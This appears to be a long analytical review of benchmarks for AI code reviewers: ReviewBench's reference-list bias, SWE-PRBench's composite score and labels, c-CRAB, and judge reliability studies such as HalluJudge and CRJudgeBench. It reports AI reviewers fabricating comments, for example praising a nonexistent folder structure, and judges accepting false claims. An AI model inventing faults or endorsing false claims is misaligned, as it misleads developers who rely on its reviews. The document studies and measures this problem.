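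GitHub took this approach for ReviewBench, a benchmark it released in October 2026. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the benchmark's references as coming from multiple sources. The benchmark has 219 pull requests and 2,623 accepted findings, an average of about 12 per pull request. The software company LangChain built an unrelated benchmark of the same name from its own trusted reviewers' comments (Hollon, 2026, *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench*).

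According to press coverage of the release, GitHub's own Copilot supplied 1,185 of those findings, or 45%. This can favour Copilot even if every finding is correct. Suppose two tools review the shop's diff, and each posts two true comments:

- **Tool A:** a discount over 100 gives a negative total, and the result is not rounded.
- **Tool B:** a discount over 100 gives a negative total, and a negative discount raises the price.

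The human reviewers' list contains the negative total and the basket page. If the benchmark's makers also collect and validate findings from Tool A, but not from Tool B, the list gains the rounding issue and the scores are:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 100% | 67% |
| Tool B | 50% | 33% |

The tools did equally well, but only Tool A's new finding counts. If the makers had collected findings from Tool B instead, the scores would be reversed. With findings from both, each tool would have 100% precision and 50% recall.

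A new tool faces the same disadvantage as Tool B, because nobody has added its findings to the list yet. The bias will be small if the contributing tools have already found nearly every problem, and large if each tool tends to find different ones. Pogorelec notes that models from different providers can catch issues the others miss, which suggests the overlap is far from complete.

Graders could estimate the bias by removing the findings that only Copilot supplied and scoring Copilot again. This would put Copilot in the same position as a tool that had not contributed to the list. It would also help if graders kept the list up to date by checking each new tool's unmatched comments, and rescored all the tools whenever they added a finding.

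ReviewBench's validation figure of 96.6% covers only findings that had already been accepted, so it is evidence that few entries are wrong. It doesn't measure how many true findings the checks rejected, or how many issues no source found.

GitHub also used the benchmark to develop Copilot's review settings. In one test, two models together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup with one model. Comparisons between two versions of Copilot are less exposed to the bias than comparisons with a rival, but a setup that resembles the Copilot version that supplied the findings could still have an advantage.

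Other companies have changed a reference list and then competed on it. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* traces tests by two vendors, Greptile and Augment, to the same 50 pull requests. Augment added to the list of known issues and then finished first. According to DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, Greptile scored either 82% or 45% on the same repositories, depending on who ran the test. The longer list may not have caused that gap, and Qodo and DeepSource both sell competing tools. The added issues may all be real, but as the example of the two tools shows, an entirely accurate list can still favour the company that extended it.

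### Testing only the known issues

The remaining option is to leave unmatched comments out of the score. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, do this with a benchmark called c-CRAB, which has 184 pull requests. They turned 234 human review comments into tests, small programs that check whether the code has the problem a reviewer raised. The evaluation has three steps:

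1. The AI reviewer comments on the pull request.
2. A separate coding agent edits the code in response to the review.
3. The evaluators run the tests on the edited code, and a pass counts as catching the human reviewer's issue.

In one pull request, a human reviewer pointed out that a function would raise an error on the input `[1]` instead of rejecting it. OpenAI's Codex made the same point in different words and added that empty lists could also cause errors. The two comments had a BLEU score of zero, but the coding agent's edit passed the test. Codex received credit for the shared issue and neither gained nor lost credit for mentioning empty lists.

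The method can fail a comment that identifies the same problem as the human reviewer but suggests a different fix. In another pull request, a human reviewer objected to a database field that limited text to 200 characters and asked for a `TextField` instead. Claude Code also noticed that the limit might be too short, but recommended raising it to 400 or documenting it. The test looked for `TextField` in the code, so the edit failed, although a language-model judge had accepted that the two comments raised the same concern. SWE-PRBench would label Claude Code's comment PLAUSIBLE if the judge considered the two fixes different kinds of change, even though both comments identified the same problem.

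Running code removes the need for a judge to decide whether two comments match, but it reveals little about the rest of the review. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI tools together solved only about 40% of the tasks in c-CRAB, and that the tools' comments often dealt with different aspects of the code than the human reviewers' did. They consider many of those comments valuable, but c-CRAB gives no credit for them.

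It usually doesn't penalize fabricated comments either. The coupon comment might send the coding agent looking for `check_coupon()`, but the score would change only if the agent then made an edit that affected a test. A tool could even benefit from posting many doubtful comments, since any of them might prompt the right edit. Someone choosing a tool would therefore need a separate count of the false comments in its reviews, which requires checking the unmatched comments against the code.

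## How the labels change a model's score

SWE-PRBench counts the false comments in a review, but it ranks models by a composite score in which that count is only one of eight terms. Kumar calculates the score for each pull request like this:

score = 0.40 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.15 × alignment + 0.10 × actionability + 0.05 × efficiency − 0.25 × fabrication rate − 0.15 × redundancy − 0.10 × excess plausible comments

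| Term | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | +0.40 | Share of the human comments that the AI matched |
| Precision | +0.25 | Kumar gives no definition |
| Alignment | +0.15 | How similar in meaning the matched comments are |
| Actionability | +0.10 | How easily the author could act on the AI's comments, cut by 80% if none is CONFIRMED |
| Efficiency | +0.05 | CONFIRMED comments ÷ all AI comments |
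| Fabrication rate | −0.25 | FABRICATED comments ÷ all AI comments |
| Redundancy | −0.15 | Repetition among the AI's comments |
| Excess plausible comments | −0.10 | How far the PLAUSIBLE share goes above 70% |

The program raises negative results to 0 and caps results at 1, though the cap has no effect because the positive weights add up to only 0.95.

A model's overall score is a weighted average over the pull requests. Each pull request's weight is the logarithm of one plus its number of human comments, so one with 25 human comments counts about 2.35 times as much as one with three. High recall is impossible on the most heavily weighted pull requests, because the prompt asks for four to six comments and each can match only one human comment. On a pull request with 25 human comments, a flawless review with six comments would have a recall of at most 24%.

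### One pull request, scored twice

Suppose an AI reviewer posts five comments on a pull request that has four human comments. The judge labels one CONFIRMED, three PLAUSIBLE and one FABRICATED. Recall is then 25%, and efficiency and the fabrication rate are both 20%. The PLAUSIBLE share is 60%, below the threshold. For the remaining terms, assume an alignment of 0.60, an actionability of 0.50 and no redundancy.

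That leaves precision. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of *CR-Bench-v2*, reports both precision and the usefulness rate, which suggest two readings. In SWE-PRBench's labels, these are:

- **Strict:** CONFIRMED ÷ all comments, which is 20% here
- **Generous:** (CONFIRMED + PLAUSIBLE) ÷ all comments, which is 80% here

The strict reading of precision is the usual definition, but it makes precision identical to efficiency, so the formula would include the same number twice, which would be odd. The generous reading equals one minus the fabrication rate, so the formula would penalize the AI twice for each fabricated comment.

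Now suppose the judge had labelled the fabricated comment PLAUSIBLE instead:

| Term | FABRICATED | PLAUSIBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alignment | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Actionability | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Efficiency | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fabrication rate | −0.05 | 0 |
| Excess plausible comments | 0 | −0.01 |
| Precision (strict / generous) | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.25 |
| Score (strict / generous) | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.29 / 0.49 |

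The fabrication term alone raises the score by 0.05. The new label also increases the PLAUSIBLE share to 80%, which lowers the score by 0.01 if the penalty is simply the excess over 70%. Kumar does not give the exact rule. If the program scales the excess so that an entirely PLAUSIBLE review gets the full penalty, the reduction is 0.033 and the strict score rises only to 0.27.

The relabelled comment would also become eligible for the second matching stage, where the program might pair it with one of the three unmatched human comments. If such pairs count in full, the strict score becomes 0.46. The models that Pan and colleagues tested as judges caught at most 21% of the untrustworthy comments, so this kind of relabelling is a realistic error.

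The fourth-ranked model scores 0.147 and the fifth scores 0.113, a gap of 0.034. Changing one label can move a single pull request's score by more than that, but it barely changes an average over 100 pull requests. To close the gap through the fabrication term alone, the judge would have to relabel about 14% of a model's comments, or about 7% under the generous reading. It would also have to treat the two models differently, because equal leniency would raise both scores.

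### The results for eight models

Here are Kumar's results on 100 pull requests. Configuration A contains the diff and a short summary, B adds surrounding code, and C also adds outlines of the tests. The detection rate is the share of human-flagged issues that a model raised in configuration A, and the fabrication rate is an average over all three configurations.

| Model | Score A | Score B | Score C | Overall | Detection (A) | Fabrication |
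|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.172 | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.153 | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.152 | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.150 | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 | 30.5% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.113 | 22.0% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.108 | 21.0% | 35.3% |
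| Mistral Small | 0.131 | 0.080 | 0.091 | 0.106 | 25.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.088 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 22.3% | 41.7% |

Detection rates ranged from 21.0% to 31.2%, although the paper's abstract gives 15–31%. Based on their fabrication rates, GPT-4o would make about one false comment in a five-comment review, and Llama would make about two.

The order of the top four models means little. Kumar found no statistically significant difference between them, though the gap to the fifth was significant. The overall score is also not the plain average of the three configurations, and Kumar does not explain why. A plain average would put Haiku fourth, at 0.142, instead of first.

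Some of the scores also reflect formatting problems. Haiku got a zero on 11 of its 300 reviews because the program could not read Haiku's output. Llama's score was halved on 30 reviews because the program could not read the judge's answer.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini detected almost the same share of issues, but GPT-4o-mini's fabrication rate was 16 percentage points higher. The fabrication term should separate their composite scores by 0.04, yet the scores differ by only 0.005. Other terms may have offset the penalty, or the floor at zero may have limited it. Under the strict reading, a review that matches no human comment can earn at most 0.02, from actionability, so fabricated comments can lower its score by no more than that.

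The published scores fit the strict reading better. Under the generous reading, GPT-4o's recall, precision and fabrication terms alone would give it about 0.24 in configuration A, if its fabrication rate there was close to its average. Its actual score was 0.134, so redundancy and excess plausible comments would have had to subtract at least 0.11, out of a plausible maximum of about 0.18. That would require a lot of repetition in a list of about five comments.

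### Why "FPR" is a misleading name

Kumar's results call the fabrication rate "FPR", the usual abbreviation for false positive rate. In statistics, a false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm:

false positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + harmless cases correctly left alone)

Suppose a diff contains 200 sound lines, and one of the AI's five comments invents a fault in one of them. The false positive rate per line is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. Kumar's figure divides by the number of comments instead, so it would be 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. A grader can't easily calculate the first rate for code review, because it isn't clear whether the harmless cases are lines, functions or all the bugs the code might have had.

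Kumar's measure is closer to a false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are false. Benchmarks that count every unmatched comment as a false positive would give a different figure, 80% if one of the five comments matched. Comparing "false positives" across papers therefore requires checking each paper's denominator and whether it counts plausible comments as false positives.

### Did more context make the reviews worse?

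All eight models scored highest in configuration A, which gave them only the diff and summary. Kumar writes that they "degrade monotonically" from A to C, meaning that each addition of context lowers the score, but the table shows two models improving from B to C. Mistral Large 3 rose from 0.125 to 0.135, and Mistral Small from 0.080 to 0.091. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini fell by only 0.003 and 0.002 at that step.

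Most of the fall from A to B came from issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file. On those pull requests, Sonnet's score dropped from 0.22 to 0.10 and DeepSeek's from 0.20 to 0.10. On issues visible in the changed lines, Sonnet's score rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.19. The drop is surprising because surrounding code should help most with the issues that depend on it.

Kumar's explanation is that models lose track of which lines have changed when the prompt also contains unchanged code. Length alone probably isn't the cause, since the prompts grow only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. But some models may instead have mistaken the extracts, which show the code before the pull request, for the current code.

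The composite score makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Sonnet's score fell by 0.068 from configuration A to C. That drop could come from missing more of the human reviewers' issues (recall down 17 percentage points), inventing more problems (fabrication rate up 27 points), or a mixture of the two. Kumar reports detection only for A and averages the fabrication rate over all three configurations, so the published tables don't show which happened.

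Kumar advises teams to give AI reviewers only the diff. That is reasonable for these models and prompts, but it may not apply to reviewers that search the repository themselves. In AACR-Bench, searching the repository raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision.

### Newer models

The eight models are now out of date, and more recent tests mostly measure something else. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) is the closest to a rerun. It used 100 of SWE-PRBench's pull requests, also with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the Sonnet in Kumar's table. The paper compares ways of combining several copies of the model and reports F1 scores from 0.457 to 0.533, but not the composite score or the fabrication rate.

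These F1 scores can't be compared with Kumar's results. A reviewer with Sonnet 4.6's recall of 29.7% would have an F1 of at most 0.458, even with perfect precision, but a single Sonnet 4.5 reviewer scored 0.495. The two evaluations must differ in their prompts, their matching or their choice of pull requests.

F1 is also the same whether a comment is labelled PLAUSIBLE or FABRICATED. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, one copy of the model wrote a review with several hedged concerns, and a second copy, acting as critic, agreed with them and added another. The judge labelled three of the five resulting comments FABRICATED because they were too thin or speculative. Kumar's formula would deduct 0.15 for those three labels, and nothing if the judge had called the comments PLAUSIBLE. The pull request's F1 would be 0.250 either way.

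Qiu and Gill then required the critic either to cite code when it disagreed or to say that it had only a doubt, which the reviewer had to resolve with evidence. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533. The new rule may well have reduced fabrication too, but F1 can't show whether it did.

Current models find more on some other tests. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, eight models, including GPT-6 sol and Grok 4.6, found between 32.5% and 78.1% of 265 real security flaws. The paper counts findings that match no known flaw but does not treat them as false positives, so it has no fabrication rate either. In *PROBE*, where agents search whole repositories for bugs, Claude Opus 5 found 21.2% of 755 known bugs, more than twice Claude Sonnet 5's 9.5%. About 10% of each model's findings matched a known bug.

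A higher detection rate on another benchmark is also weak evidence of progress. Haiku 4.5 raised 30.6% of the human reviewers' issues in SWE-PRBench but found 63.0% of the known defects in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the tasks and the grading.

AI reviewers still fabricate comments. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* describes a file of instructions for coding agents that referred to a nonexistent folder. A human reviewer objected, but the AI reviewer OpenCode praised the file for its "correct folder structure". This is one of three cases the researchers checked by hand, and they did not calculate a fabrication rate.

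### Which reviews the formula rewards

The table scores some invented reviews to show the formula's incentives. Each row is a review of the same pull request, which has four human comments, under the same assumptions as before. Alignment is zero when no comments match.

| Review | CONFIRMED | PLAUSIBLE | FABRICATED | Strict score | Generous score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe match | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
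| One match and some extra observations | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Many bold comments | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Only extra observations | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Only fabrications | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The best strategy is to post only one comment, one that a human reviewer is sure to have made. Under the strict reading, adding three true observations lowers the score from 0.54 to 0.31. Nearly all of that drop comes from lower precision and efficiency, and the explicit penalty for excess plausible comments accounts for only 0.005.

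The strict reading also gives five true observations the same score as five fabrications if no human reviewer made the same points. The third label was meant to distinguish the two. It does under the generous reading, but a tool can then score 0.23 with comments that are merely safe, which is higher than any model's score in Kumar's table.

The strict score can discourage a careful reviewer from adding a true comment and reward a careless one for guessing, because the effect of another comment depends on what the review already contains. After one safe match, a second match adds 0.10 to the score, while a PLAUSIBLE comment lowers it by 0.15. A reviewer that knows its second comment is true should therefore post it only if it has at least a 60% chance of matching a human comment. In the earlier review, with one CONFIRMED comment, three PLAUSIBLE and one FABRICATED, a sixth comment adds 0.15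 if it matches and lowers the score by only 0.04 if it is fabricated. A comment that will be one or the other therefore raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above about 23%.

In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code was bold with Opus 4.6 and more cautious with Opus 4.8. The bold setups, including one with a Qwen model, had a recall of 23–29% and a precision of 7–8%. With Opus 4.8, recall was 13% and precision 16%. If these figures had come from SWE-PRBench, the recall, precision and efficiency terms would total about 0.13 for a typical bold setup and 0.10 for the cautious one. The bold reviewer would still score higher unless its fabrication rate was at least 11 percentage points above the cautious one's or it lost more on the other terms.

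A heavier penalty for false comments would favour caution, but it would also lead to more missed bugs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) tested a similar penalty while training a model to judge whether solutions to programming problems were correct. Deducting reward whenever the model accepted a wrong solution raised precision on hard problems from 77.8% to 81.0% but lowered recall from 76.7% to 62.9%. Code review is a different task, and the same gain in precision may reduce recall less there. Still, OpenAI's specialised security reviewer found a share of flaws 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model did in OpenAI's general coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

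No set of weights suits everyone. A team that reviews code for a bank's payment system may accept two false warnings for each real bug the tool finds, but a small volunteer project may turn the tool off after a week of false warnings.

### Reporting the shares separately

An evaluator can leave that choice to the reader by publishing the CONFIRMED, PLAUSIBLE and FABRICATED shares beside recall and the number of comments. Among the invented reviews, the one with extra observations and the bold one have almost the same strict score, 0.31 and 0.30. The shares show that the first contains no fabrications and that 40% of the second is fabricated. Recall shows that the bold reviewer caught two of the four human comments, while the other caught one.

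Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have nearly identical overall scores (0.153 and 0.152) but different fabrication rates (34.6% and 22.7%), so a team's choice between them may still matter. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar and colleagues ran both models on a separate benchmark of 50 pull requests with 136 reference comments. Haiku produced 56 matched and 116 unmatched comments, and Sonnet produced 30 and 55. Haiku therefore found nearly twice as many known issues but also gave developers about twice as many comments to read. These counts don't show how many of the unmatched comments were true.

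Reporting the measures separately also lets readers see which results depend on the judge. In *CR-Bench-v2*, GPT-5-mini's first-draft reviews had a usefulness rate of 95.5% according to one judge and 36.6% according to another, while the two judges put its detection of known bugs at 25.9% and 23.0%. Readers can therefore trust the detection rate more than the usefulness rate, which they could not tell from a composite score.

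A simpler ratio would not solve the problem. *CR-Bench* calculates a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the number of useful comments by the number of noise comments. For the review with one fabricated comment out of five, the ratio is 4. If the judge relabels that comment as a valid suggestion, the noise count falls to zero and the ratio becomes infinite. The delivery company DoorDash, which tests its AI reviewer by replaying old pull requests, also concluded that no single metric could show where and how far to trust the reviewer.

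Even the three shares can mislead if a tool filters its comments before posting them. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) points out that a filter can raise precision by deleting comments that are likely to be wrong, but precision doesn't measure how many of the deleted comments were right. Suppose a tool drafts ten comments, four of them fabricated, and its filter deletes those four along with three true ones. The fabrication rate falls from 40% to zero, but the developer doesn't see the three true comments. To judge such a filter, an evaluator has to label the deleted comments as well as the posted ones.

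## How reliably graders recognise fabricated comments

Every fabrication rate depends on a grader recognising which comments are false. To test a grader, evaluators usually have another grader label some of the same comments and measure how often the two agree.

The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders label 100 comments, and each calls 10 of them fabricated and 90 sound. They agree on 90 comments, which seems high. But they would agree on about 82 if both handed out their labels at random, because both would call about 81 comments sound (0.9 × 0.9) and one fabricated (0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

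κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This is a fairer summary than 90% agreement, because the graders each marked ten comments as fabricated but had only five in common.

Kappa measures agreement and not accuracy. Two graders who make the same mistakes will have a high kappa.

### Thirty comments from SWE-PRBench

To validate the judge, Kumar sampled 30 comments it had labelled, ten for each label. A second grader, whom Kumar doesn't identify, applied the rubric to them using a form that hid the judge's verdicts. The two agreed on 25 of the 30 comments, or 83.3%. Because the judge had used each label equally often in the sample, chance agreement is one third, and kappa is (0.833 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.75.

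The judge and the second grader agreed on 25 of 30 comments, but a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate runs from about 66% to 93%, which corresponds to a kappa between 0.50 and 0.89.

The evidence about fabrication is even more limited, because only ten of the comments were labelled FABRICATED. Kumar does not say which labels the five disagreements concerned, so the second grader may have accepted all ten FABRICATED labels or rejected as many as five.

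Sampling comments by the judge's labels measures how often each label is correct. Even a larger sample of this kind wouldn't directly measure how many fabrications the judge misses, because those are mixed in with the comments it labelled PLAUSIBLE or CONFIRMED.

Suppose that all ten FABRICATED labels were right, that two of the ten PLAUSIBLE comments were really fabricated, and that the other three disagreements were about whether a comment matched a human one. Here are two judges that would both fit that sample, each labelling 1,000 comments:

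| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled CONFIRMED | 250 | 250 |
| Labelled PLAUSIBLE | 450 | 650 |
| Labelled FABRICATED | 300 | 100 |
| Fabrications missed (20% of PLAUSIBLE) | 90 | 130 |
| Share of all fabrications caught | 77% | 43% |

Both judges would have a kappa of 0.75 on the 30 comments, but the second misses more than half of the fabrications.

An evaluator who knows how many comments received each label can correct for this by weighting the sample, as in the table. But ten PLAUSIBLE comments are too few for a useful estimate. Even if the second grader had found nothing wrong with any of them, up to 28% of all PLAUSIBLE comments could still be fabricated.

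Kumar also had a second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, relabel 127 comments that GPT-4o-mini had written on ten pull requests. The judges agreed on 78.7% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.616. About half of the drop in kappa from 0.75 comes from more disagreement. The rest is because the labels were less evenly spread in this sample, which raised chance agreement from 33% to about 45%.

Agreement was lowest in configuration B and highest in C. Kumar suggests that the reviewer fabricated more in C, which made the FABRICATED label easier to apply. Both judges scored configuration A best and C worst, so at least that ordering doesn't depend on which judge is used.

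The second judge provides weaker evidence that the individual labels are right, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models that found the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

### How well people agree

Human graders are the usual standard for testing an AI judge, but they disagree with each other about fabrication. In the December 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, two annotators with at least five years' experience in computing practised on two rounds of 150 samples. On code review comments, their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.36 in the first round. A senior researcher then settled the disagreements and explained the decisions, the team rewrote its guidelines, and kappa rose to 0.56 in the second round.

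Agreement between the annotators reached 0.98 only after they had discussed their remaining disagreements, so it shows that they could settle on an answer together but doesn't show that two people working separately would give the same one. They then divided the rest of the comments between them and checked each other's labels.

Two annotators for Tantithamthavorn and colleagues agreed much more often. They independently labelled 143 comments from Atlassian's AI reviewer in three rounds, with kappas of 0.78, 0.81 and 0.84. They discussed their disagreements between rounds, and a third person broke ties.

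HalluJudge's annotators had an easier task than Liu and colleagues' in at least two ways. They chose between two labels, hallucinated or not, while Liu and colleagues' annotators also had to separate out "unsure" and "uninformative" comments. Under HalluJudge's definition, a claim fails if the diff doesn't support it, so its annotators didn't have to decide whether a claim about unseen code was true. A strict rule like this can make graders more consistent without making their labels more accurate about which claims are true.

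AI judges can match people closely on questions that don't require checking facts. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), agreement between an AI judge and human annotators on review comments, measured by kappa, was 1.00 for civility, 0.88 for comment type, 0.85 for relevance and 0.64 for clarity. A comment about a function that doesn't exist, such as `check_coupon()`, could still be civil, relevant and clear, so good agreement on these qualities is weak evidence that a judge would notice the fabrication.

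### HalluJudge at Atlassian

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues used their 143 labelled comments, 32 of them hallucinated, to test HalluJudge. They tried four prompts with each of two models, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1:

- **Direct:** the definition of a hallucinated comment and the scoring scale, with no further guidance.
- **Few-shot:** the same, plus one example for each of the five scores.
- **Multi-step:** a fixed procedure in which the judge traces each claim to lines in the diff, looks for conflicts, and then decides.
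- **Tree of thoughts:** the judge first argues that the comment is supported, then that it isn't, maps its claims to the diff, checks its scope, and weighs the results.

| Prompt | F1, Gemini 3 | F1, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Direct | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Multi-step | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Few-shot | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The judge did slightly worse with examples and a step-by-step procedure than with the plain prompt. Combining all four prompts didn't help either, and gave Gemini 3 an F1 of 0.81.

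The direct prompt cost about $0.009 per comment with Gemini 3 and $0.004 with GPT-5.1. The paper's abstract lists the $0.009 cost alongside the F1 of 0.85, but that score belongs to the tree-of-thoughts prompt, which cost about $0.014 per comment. Both prompts are cheap to run. Checking all of the roughly 40,000 comments that Atlassian's tool writes each month would cost about $360 using the direct prompt with Gemini 3.

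The best prompt also had a precision and recall of 0.85. These scores are probably averages over the hallucinated and sound comments, because catching 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments would give a recall of 0.84, and catching 28 would give 0.88. If the average weights both groups equally, the scores imply that the judge caught 25 of the 32. If it weights them by size, the judge caught between 18 and 23. So the judge probably missed between 7 and 14 hallucinated comments, a fifth to nearly a half of them.

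Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge with developers' reactions. They collected 2,000 comments the review tool had posted over three months. Developers had reacted to 557 of them, giving 370 a thumbs-up. Among the comments that HalluJudge classified as sound, 67–72% had a thumbs-up, depending on the prompt and model.

The paper describes this as good alignment, but developers gave a thumbs-up to 66% of all rated comments. With the direct prompt and Gemini 3, the figures imply that developers liked about 69% of the comments HalluJudge passed and about 62% of those it would have blocked. Filtering with HalluJudge would therefore have removed about 130 comments that developers liked.

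Some of those developers may have been polite or overlooked an error. Others may have found a comment useful even though the diff didn't support one of its claims. Thumbs-up reactions are a poor test of whether a judge recognises false claims, but they suggest that filtering with this judge would remove some comments developers find useful.

Automatic measures that don't involve a judge do much worse. Liu and colleagues tested 26 of them on their labelled comments, including how confident the model was in each word and how similar the comment was to the code. They scored each measure by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated comment above a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best single measure reached 0.57, and combining several reached 0.69. One difficulty is that models can be confident when they are wrong. In the comment that asked for `tlsClientConfig` in a call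 that already had it, the names copied from the code had high confidence scores.

### CRJudgeBench

Pan and colleagues built a larger and harder test. CRJudgeBench contains 1,199 review comments from popular, mainly Python projects, with 764 that are technically correct and 435 that the paper calls untrustworthy. Only 65 of the untrustworthy comments are real mistakes by human reviewers. Pan and colleagues made the other 370 by altering correct comments in one of three ways, and three Python experts checked that each altered comment was wrong. Here is how the alterations would apply to the first engineer's comment on the shop's diff, "A discount over 100 gives a negative total":

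| Alteration | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a statement | 130 | "A discount over 100 does not give a negative total." |
| Swap a name | 88 | In a comment that names `total_price()`, the name becomes `total_price_impl()`. |
| Move the comment | 152 | The wording stays the same, but the comment is now attached to code that another comment was about. |

With the repository to search, the judges had to label a test set of 229 correct comments and 130 untrustworthy ones:

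| Judge | Untrustworthy comments caught | Correct comments accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 37.7% | 98.7% | 76.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 20.8% | 98.7% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 19.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.3% | 96.1% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 98.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.2% | 97.4% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 2.3% | 87.8% | 56.8% |

A judge that accepted every comment would have an accuracy of 63.8%. Claude Opus 5 did only slightly better, catching 15 of the 130 untrustworthy comments. Qwen3-Coder did worse than accepting everything, because 28 of the 31 comments it rejected were correct.

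### How Sentinel gathers evidence

Sentinel is the same Qwen3-Coder model after Pan and colleagues trained it for this task. It reads the comment, then investigates by issuing one command at a time, for example to search for a function or print part of a file. It gets each result before choosing the next command and has up to 30 steps to reach a verdict.

The training concentrates on how to investigate:

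1. The untrained model tries to judge a comment, and the software records every step.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, steps in at important moments, for example after a code search or just before the verdict. It knows the right answer and proposes what to do next, but it must not reveal the answer.
3. The software runs the proposed command. GPT-5.6 Sol then checks in a fresh session whether the step was useful and whether it gave the answer away.
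4. The smaller model learns to produce the approved steps, then tries the comments again, and the process repeats.

In the "Unused import" case, for instance, the lesson was to look at the proposed change before concluding that an import didn't exist. Each of the two training rounds used about 4,600 such steps. After them, the model caught 49 untrustworthy comments, up from 3, and rejected fewer correct ones.

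The gain may be smaller on other comments. The training and test sets use different pull requests, but both contain the same three kinds of alteration and come from the same small group of projects. Sentinel may partly have learned to spot a reversed sentence or a misplaced comment, and fabrications that an AI reviewer writes on its own may look different.

### Credit for repairing a comment

The catch rates also depend on an unusual scoring rule. Pan and colleagues noticed that a judge sometimes found the error in a comment, corrected it, and then judged the corrected version. They counted this as a catch even if the judge's final verdict was that the comment was correct.

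Suppose the judge reads, "This adds the discount to the subtotal, so a discount over 100 gives a negative total." The judge notes that the code subtracts the discount, assumes the reviewer meant to write "subtracts", and accepts the comment. The rule counts this as catching the error, even though the judge accepted the comment.

Counting repairs as successes is reasonable for measuring whether a judge understands the code. But a team that uses the judge as a filter sees only the verdict, so the false comment would still reach the developer. The paper doesn't report how many successes came from repairs. Counting them can only raise a judge's score, so the 37.7% for Sentinel and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 are upper limits on the share of untrustworthy comments their verdicts rejected.

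The paper and its appendices also give no results for each type of alteration. This matters because moved comments make up about 35% of the untrustworthy ones, and many of them are true statements in the wrong place. Kumar's tests ignore position, so a judge could miss all of these and still be good at recognising fabrication as SWE-PRBench defines it.

If the test set has the same mix as the whole benchmark, about 45 of its 130 untrustworthy comments are moved ones. The most favourable case for the judges is that they missed all 45 and every success was among the other 85. Sentinel would then have caught about 58% of those 85, GLM-5.3 32% and Claude Opus 5 18%. Most of the general models would still have missed the large majority of false statements.

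### Judges that accept too much

All seven judges in CRJudgeBench called at least 85% of the comments correct, although only 64% were. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency to overrate comments in 14 older models, using naturally occurring false comments written by AI. The comments were feedback on 366 faulty programs by students learning Python. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling feedback from five of the models that wrote it, and labels already existed for a sixth.

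About 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Roughly a fifth of the invalid comments referred to code that didn't exist, and the rest made incorrect suggestions. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but also rejected 16% of the valid comments.

The judges tended to miss the same comments, which limited the benefit of using several. Of the invalid comments, 26% were missed by all 14 judges and only 2% were caught by all 14. A majority vote caught 19.2%, and Jain and colleagues raised this to only 30.9% by rejecting any comment that at least four judges objected to.

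Although the judges are lenient towards comments, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) shows that models often reject correct programs as faulty, and do so more often when the prompt asks them to explain the fault and propose a fix. The two biases may have a common cause. Most review comments report a problem, so a judge that tends to rate code as faulty will also tend to accept a comment that reports a fault. This would not explain why judges accept reversed or misplaced comments, though, and neither study tests this explanation.

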